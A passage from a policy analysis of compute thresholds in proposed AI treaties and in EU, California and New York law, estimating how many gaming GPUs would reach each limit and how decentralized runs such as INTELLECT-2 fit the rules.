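- 10^22 FLOP. Below this, developers can train without permission. Above it, they need approval, and inspectors can monitor the run.
- 10^23 FLOP. Nobody may use more than this to train a finished model further, including any model that predates the treaty.
- 10^24 FLOP. Nobody may train a new model with more than this.

A government would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. These rules would have applied to the Tsinghua team's Puro-2B, which took only about $6,900 of card time. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B also fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft separately restricts research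 on decentralized training methods that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored facilities, so it could stop later projects of this kind even if they stayed below 10^24 FLOP.

Developers would count the operations they performed or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so they couldn't lower the total by training in FP8.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident.

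A determined hobbyist could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit with gaming cards. The table uses the cautious rate for the RTX 4090 and the measured FP8 rate for the RTX 5090, and prices the RTX 5090s at the Tsinghua team's $0.31 an hour.

| Training compute | RTX 4090s, 100 days | RTX 5090s, 100 days | RTX 4090s, one year | RTX 5090s, one year | RTX 5090 card time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 2 | $4,300 |
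| 10^23 | 175 | 58 | 48 | 16 | $43,000 |
| 10^24 | 1,750 | 580 | 480 | 160 | $430,000 |

At Puro-2B's unrounded speed, the 580 and 58 become 560 and 56.

The evidence for these counts is stronger than for those at 10^25 and 10^26. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^23 FLOP run trains a model with about 29 billion parameters, a size that Sun and colleagues and the LLMQ team both tested on RTX 4090s. A 10^24 FLOP run trains one with about 91 billion, which neither group pretrained, but the cards would sit idle much less than at 10^25. With 3,900 texts in a batch, the idle-time formula gives 13% for 580 cards and 60% for 5,800.

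### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain figures for training compute. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

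Some of the proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster. The numbers in parentheses are these limits expressed in RTX 4090s at their BF16 peak.

| Proposal | Training monitored or licensed above | Training banned above | Clusters monitored or licensed above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s (96 cards) | no limit |
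| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (605) | 10^19 FLOP/s (60,500) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (6,050) | 10^20 FLOP/s (605,000) |

The proposed bans at 10^27 and 10^24 FLOP differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban at 10^27 would allow twice the compute of Grok 4. Reaching that level in 100 days would take 1.75 million RTX 4090s, more than the roughly one million that gamers seem to own, so gaming cards are a minor concern for the bans that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose. Reaching 10^24 in the same time would take 1,750 cards, fewer than a single mining company bought in 2021.

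### Sixteen H100s in gaming cards

The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires owners to register any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The requirement covers any chips that can train or run AI models, so it includes gaming cards.

Sixteen H100s have a combined FP16 speed of 16 × 989 = 15,824 teraFLOPS. Gaming cards are as fast in FP16 with 32-bit accumulation as in BF16, so it takes at least 96 RTX 4090s or 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit.

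The memory limit is stricter for gaming cards, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and 54 RTX 4090s or 41 RTX 5090s exceed that. Scher and colleagues included memory to make it harder to split a prohibited run among many small clusters.

The draft also gives the speed limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. If regulators used the number format that gives each card its highest TPP, as American export rules do, an RTX 4090 would have a TPP of 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285, a third of an H100's, and half as many cards would reach the limit.

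| Measure | Limit | RTX 4090s above the limit | RTX 5090s above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP16, 32-bit sums | 15,824 teraFLOPS | 96 | 76 |
| Memory | 1,280 gigabytes | 54 | 41 |
| TPP, highest-scoring format | 253,184 | 48 | 38 |

The two speed measures agree for an H100 but not for gaming cards, and the draft doesn't state which one takes precedence. A final text would have to settle this, or the owner of 50 RTX 4090s couldn't tell whether to register them.

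Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach the training limits. With FP8 and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the measured FP8 rate, 76 RTX 5090s would take almost exactly as long. But the memory limit allows only 40 RTX 5090s without registration, and those would take two weeks to reach 10^22 and four years to reach 10^24.

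Sun and colleagues' 64 RTX 4090s would also have needed registration because of the memory limit. They are equivalent to fewer than 11 H100s in speed but have 1,536 gigabytes of memory. Puro-2B's 96 RTX 5090s were over the registration limit by every measure, while the 24 cards in its first phase were under it.

Chips count as one cluster if any of three conditions holds: they are in the same place, their computers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work together on the same job over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because ordinary internet connections are slower than that. The third condition has no minimum speed, so it would cover Pluralis-8B's roughly 100 cards even though the contributors' machines were in different places. Even a single card lent to such a project would be part of a cluster that has to be in a monitored facility. Rahman (2026)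 found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could exceed existing and proposed thresholds with distributed hardware, though at a higher cost than in one data center.

### Who owns 50 to 100 gaming cards

The second reason for choosing 16 is that few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards reach the same limits for much less. At launch prices, the compute limit takes about $150,000 worth of cards, either 96 RTX 4090s or 76 RTX 5090s. Enough cards to reach the memory limit cost only $86,000 for RTX 4090s or $82,000 for RTX 5090s. Servers add to the cost, and the 2026 shortage has raised card prices, but many small organizations could still afford a cluster of this size.

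There doesn't seem to be a public count of such clusters. The likeliest owners are organizations that use graphics cards for their work:

- Render farms calculate images and animation for film studios, advertisers and architects. Much of their software runs well on gaming cards. Seven servers with eight RTX 4090s each would exceed the memory limit.
- University laboratories buy gaming cards because they are cheap for research. The Puro-2B and MEPipe clusters are both examples of the size in question.
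- Small firms rent out servers by the hour, run image generators or train models for their own products. Some former Ethereum miners also have the necessary space, power and cards. Nine mining computers with six RTX 3090s each have as much memory as 54 RTX 4090s.

A large internet café could also exceed the memory limit. If each computer had an 8-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4060, 161 computers would be enough, although together they would be only about as fast as five H100s.

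Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. A render farm or laboratory could probably do that, but an internet café couldn't, because its customers sit at the machines. The draft allows lighter checks on clusters that are unlikely to be used for AI, but the café would still have to register and be monitored. An exemption for computers that people use in person, or a higher memory limit for slow cards, would avoid this.

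### The argument against low limits

Rules at this level would reach far into ordinary computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) restrict the proposals in their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, to projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and argue that a much lower limit could be impractically intrusive. To check how someone uses a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody has secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone.

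Baker and colleagues equate those 100 RTX 4090s with 33 H100s, whereas the BF16 conversion gives 17. They compare speeds in INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers, in which an RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's speed, compared with a sixth in BF16. INT8 is common for running finished models, but most training uses floating-point formats, so 17 is the better figure for a training rule. Their argument holds either way, because both figures exceed the limit of 16 H100s.

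Many ways of verifying an agreement rely on random samples and estimates. Baker and colleagues expect that with such methods, it would be hard to tell a small violation from ordinary measurement error. They also see a risk in ignoring small clusters, since a dangerous model might do harm even when run on a small scale.

Authorities would have trouble finding the clusters too. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily locate data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their analysis leaves out gaming cards, which need more than twice as much power as H100s for the same BF16 speed, so a site with RTX 4090s should be somewhat easier to notice than an H100 site of equal speed. The extra power use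 doesn't help much in finding a cluster of 54 cards, which draws about 32 kilowatts.

Registration would therefore depend largely on owners' declarations and sales records. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Six RTX 4090s just exceed one H100 when measured by BF16 throughput, and three just exceed it when measured by TPP. An architecture office that bought six computers with these cards could appear in the records, so a regulator would have to sort a few relevant purchases from many ordinary ones.

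Scher and colleagues share part of this concern. They don't want governments to monitor consumer computers, and doubt that it would be possible. They chose 16 H100s partly because lower limits would be hard to enforce, although they think the limit might have to fall to eight. Eight H100s are equivalent to 48 RTX 4090s by speed or 27 by memory.

### Falling compute needs

The main argument for low limits is that developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use a March 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute required falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's current estimate is also threefold, with a range from twofold to sixfold.

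DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024 and used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a developer could do so in December 2026 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the measured FP8 rate, that would take about 210 RTX 5090s running for 100 days, compared with 1,900 for the original 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for the yearly decline gives about 50 to 480 cards.

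The registration limit loses its effect in the same way. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, a seventh of the compute at which the ban applies. At a threefold rate, that amount would train a model as good as a 10^24 model from November 2025 by about September 2027. To keep the same models out of reach of unregistered clusters, governments would have to cut the limit every year. In RTX 4090s, counted by BF16 speed, the smallest cluster that would have to register would shrink as follows:

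| Time since the limit was set | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| One year | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Two years | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Three years | 12 | 4 | 1 |

At the central estimate, the limit would cover an enthusiast's four-card computer within three years. At the fastest rate, every owner of an RTX 4090 would have to register the card.

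Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold, a gain that would take almost two years at the average rate of progress. After such a jump, a limit that had looked safe could be too high before regulators had time to react.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would slow the fall by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. They write that the treaty might eventually have to restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The low hardware limit and the research restrictions therefore depend on each other. Without the restrictions, the limit would have to keep falling until it covered home computers.

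Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI remains well behind the leading models and society can build adequate defenses in the meantime. They expect better algorithms, more efficient hardware and decentralized training to give more people access to advanced AI capabilities. But large companies can adopt the same improvements and still have far more chips, so they will probably stay ahead.

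That reasoning applies to dangers that stronger models can help defend against, such as some cyberattacks, but not to a model that would be catastrophic even if others had better ones, which is the case Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent. A government mainly concerned with keeping pace with misuse can accept a high limit and spend more on defense. One that believes a certain level of ability must never be reached has to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

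The draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. At the central estimate, the two governments would have to agree to a threefold cut every year to keep the limits as strict as they were at signing.

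## INTELLECT-2 and further training of open-weight models

All the counts so far assume that a developer starts from nothing. Many developers start instead from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Someone else has then already spent most of the compute. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, is built on a Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba trained on about 18 trillion tokens:

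6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Repeating that work in 100 days would take about 6,100 RTX 4090s at the cautious rate, but downloading the result takes about 17 minutes at 500 Mbps. A group that wants a capable model may therefore need only enough cards for the further training. A rule that counts only new compute would miss most of the compute that went into such a model. Including the earlier training in the count could extend the rule to a hobbyist who adjusts a very large model on a few cards.

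### How INTELLECT-2 divided the work

INTELLECT-2 was the first large run of this kind on scattered hardware. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning for two weeks (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). In this method, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful answers more likely. The problem set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks.

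Each round went as follows:

1. A central cluster sent the current parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, to contributors through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. Contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
3. A program gave each answer 1 point if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, minus a penalty for missing a requested length.
4. Prime Intellect's validators checked a sample of the submissions for cheating.
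5. The central cluster compared the 16 answers to each problem and updated the parameters eight times.

When all 16 answers to a problem earned the same score, the system had nothing to compare, so it discarded them and contributors generated more.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines that took part in INTELLECT-2. The paper names 18 contributors, so some probably brought many machines each. A computer with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement. Some contributors had full servers of H100s, and the share of gaming cards in the pool is unclear.

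### Compute and measured gain

The settings allow a rough estimate of the compute. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest length that the team requested, one round of updates took

4,096 answers × 10,000 tokens × 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP.

Each round took the central cluster about 22 minutes, so it could complete about 920 rounds in two weeks, using about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly 1% of the compute Alibaba had already used for pretraining.

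The total may be too high, because the 4.5 is hard to explain as a ratio of operations. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so contributors would have had to generate 13.5 tokens for every one that the cluster trained on. The figure may instead compare the operations the two groups of chips could have performed in the time they spent. Under the laws, a threshold applies to operations performed, not to the capacity of the hardware.

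The measured gain was small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem. INTELLECT-2 showed that the division of labor works, but it is weak evidence of how much further training can improve a model, because Alibaba had already trained QwQ extensively with reinforcement learning.

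A better example of improvement with little compute comes from the same Qwen2.5 base. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its DeepSeek-R1 model. In Prime Intellect's tests, the resulting model scored 69.9 on AIME 2024, against 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the training took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. One RTX 4090 would need about nine months to do that much arithmetic.

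More reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a model. In Prime Intellect's preliminary experiments, long runs eventually collapsed, and QwQ was less stable in training than DeepSeek's version of the same base model. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder to keep stable.

### Why generating answers suits gaming cards

Contributors who generate answers work independently of one another. If a machine leaves, the run loses only that machine's unfinished answers. Slow machines don't hold up fast ones, and Prime Intellect planned to assign problems with shorter requested answers to weaker hardware.

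They also upload very little. At 4 bytes per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 40 kilobytes. In Node-0's pipeline, the uncompressed activations for a text less than half as long take 67 megabytes at every handoff. The parameters they download are much larger than the answers, but home connections usually download much faster than they upload.

Contributors to INTELLECT-2 kept generating answers with parameters two rounds old while the new ones downloaded. An answer from a slightly outdated model can still be graded as correct or incorrect, so it is still useful for training. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using parameters up to four rounds old did no measurable harm. It is less certain that this holds for much larger models.

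Gaming cards also compare better with data-center chips at generating tokens. To produce one token, a chip must read every active parameter from its memory, so generation speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. An RTX 4090 has 30% of an H100's memory bandwidth but 17% of its BF16 speed. For an RTX 5090, the figures are 53% and 21%.

The four RTX 3090s in Prime Intellect's example can together read 3,744 gigabytes of memory per second. They could read QwQ's 64 gigabytes of parameters about 58 times a second, adding one token to every answer in progress each time. The remaining 32 gigabytes of memory can store the model's intermediate results for about 12 unfinished answers of 10,000 tokens each. The cards could therefore generate at most 700 tokens per second, using about 16% of their peak arithmetic speed. At that rate, about 45 such computers, or 180 cards,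 could have supplied INTELLECT-2's central cluster if every answer had been usable.

The updates themselves remained centralized and required about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equivalent to 15 H100s at 40% utilization or about 90 RTX 4090s at the cautious rate.

### The memory limit

Generating text in BF16 takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 16 for ordinary training, but QwQ's parameters still take up 64 gigabytes, more than any gaming card can hold. Most gamers have one card, so they could have joined INTELLECT-2 only by keeping part of the model in slower main memory. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would shrink them to 16 gigabytes. However, the validators' checks were designed to detect compressed models, because a contributor could use one to do less work for the same reward.

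The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as QwQ, but far more memory:

| | QwQ-32B | A trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating, 16-bit parameters | 3 RTX 4090s | 84 |
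| Generating, 8-bit | 2 | 42 |
| Generating, 4-bit | 1 | 21 |
| Training every parameter | 22 | 670 |
| Download at 500 Mbps, 8-bit | 9 minutes | 4.4 hours |

These counts leave no room for unfinished answers or activations, so the real numbers are higher. A download of more than four hours would also leave contributors many rounds behind, unless each round took much longer.

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, solves the download problem. In one set of tests in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) trained a set only 0.26% the size of the model's own. The model lost little accuracy, scoring 16.8% rather than 17.7% on a programming test. For a trillion-parameter model, the same share would be about 5 gigabytes, which takes less than two minutes to download. But the cards still have to store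 the original parameters.

Several contributors can share a copy of the model, as they did in SYNTHETIC-2, a later Prime Intellect project that generated training data. Sharing makes each answer slower, because a model generates one token at a time and every token has to pass through all the machines. With ten machines and 50 milliseconds between each pair, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 83 minutes. The machines can work on other answers in the meantime, but each unfinished answer takes up memory.

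### INTELLECT-3 and the work of 2026

Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its next, larger run. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, is a 106-billion-parameter mixture of experts built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect used 512 H200s for about two months. At 40% utilization, the chips would have performed about 10^24 FLOP, though utilization is usually lower in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralized ones. The run also suggests that a company with access to a good cluster will prefer to use it.

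As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a larger training run on scattered machines than INTELLECT-2. Research continues, for example with *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning over a decentralized network.

Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis tackled the harder task of updating an existing model over slow connections. The shared subspace that Pluralis used for Node-0 has to be built into a model from the start, so it is hard to apply to a model somebody else has trained. Their new method instead drops a random 95% of the activations at each handoff. The sender and receiver work out the same random pattern, so they don't have to transmit it. A second, smaller group of machines sends complete activations, and its corrections arrive 20 to 25 updates late. The main group uses these late corrections to filter noise from its own. This works because further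 training changes a model slowly, and Ramasinghe and colleagues don't claim that it would work for pretraining.

They tested the method on 64 A100s with connections slowed to 200 Mbps. The method and compression of the parameter updates together raised the speed from 1,100 to 46,500 tokens per second. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, trained this way on about 60 billion tokens, scored 41% on following instructions and 21% on school mathematics, compared with 46% and 23% when trained without compression.

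The 43-fold gain is relative to a very low baseline. At 46,500 tokens per second, the 64 chips did about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s of useful work, as much as five RTX 4090s in one room would do at the cautious rate. A wider model would waste less time on communication, but the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

### The EU's one-third criterion

The AI Act's duties apply to further training only if whoever modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In its FAQ, the Commission describes such cases as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning not to meet the criterion.

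Further training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the original compute means roughly a third as many tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

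If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, a fixed figure applies. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (5.7 × 10^20 FLOP per card) ≈ 5,800 RTX 4090s for 100 days.

At the measured FP8 rate, it takes about 1,900 RTX 5090s. For other models, the fixed figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which would take 58 RTX 4090s 100 days. The number can be far higher when the original model's compute is known. For a 10^26 FLOP model, a third of the original compute would take 58,000 RTX 4090s the same 100 days.

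Typical fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this:

| Further training | FLOP | Time for one RTX 4090 at the cautious rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | 20 hours |
| Ramasinghe and colleagues' 60-billion-token run | 4.4 × 10^20 | 78 days |
| INTELLECT-2, including generation | about 4 × 10^22 | 19 years |
| A third of QwQ-32B's pretraining | 1.2 × 10^24 | 550 years |
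| A third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,600 years |

The first row is a plausible job for a small company that wants a model to handle its own documents, and it is about 700,000 times smaller than the last row. INTELLECT-2 would also have stayed below the proposed treaty's 10^23 limit on further training.

A modifier who meets the criterion must document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

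### Whether generated answers count

The Commission counts the compute used to generate data differently depending on the model. For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only operations that contribute directly to parameter updates. This would exclude generating answers for reinforcement learning and reduce INTELLECT-2's countable compute to about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of QwQ's pretraining compute.

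The Commission uses cumulative compute, a much broader measure, to decide whether a model carries systemic risk. It includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer throws away. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. The compute used to train inherited parameters also counts. Developers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data and to train a larger model whose answers they use to teach a smaller one.

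The two ways of counting can give very different results for the same run. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5, a developer starting from QwQ could do about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning before the updates alone reached a third of the original compute. Adding the inherited 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just short of the systemic-risk threshold.

The criterion also leaves a small gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another group adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the group used less than a third of the original compute, so it may not be a provider. One such modification can't take the total past 1.33 × 10^25, but repeated ones could, since three successive additions of a third multiply the compute by about 2.4. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's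 successive changes add up. The Commission could close the gap by stating that they do, and by making whoever takes a model past 10^25 responsible for it. Meanwhile, it can treat a smaller modification as significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the original training run toward its 10^26 total, along with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It has no one-third criterion. The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows California's definitions closely. Neither law specifies whether generating answers counts, but generation is such a large part of reinforcement learning that excluding it would be hard to justify.

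On its own, that definition could make anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning takes only a few hours on one GPU. California's definition of a frontier developer makes this unlikely, because it refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The more natural reading is that the fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but the person who fine-tuned it has no duties unless their own training also passes 10^26 operations.

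Under this reading, a group could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a frontier developer, although the total of 1.4 × 10^26 would be well above the 10^26 threshold. The original developer wouldn't be one either, unless it had trained another model above the threshold. The EU's criterion would cover the group, since it added more than half of the original compute.
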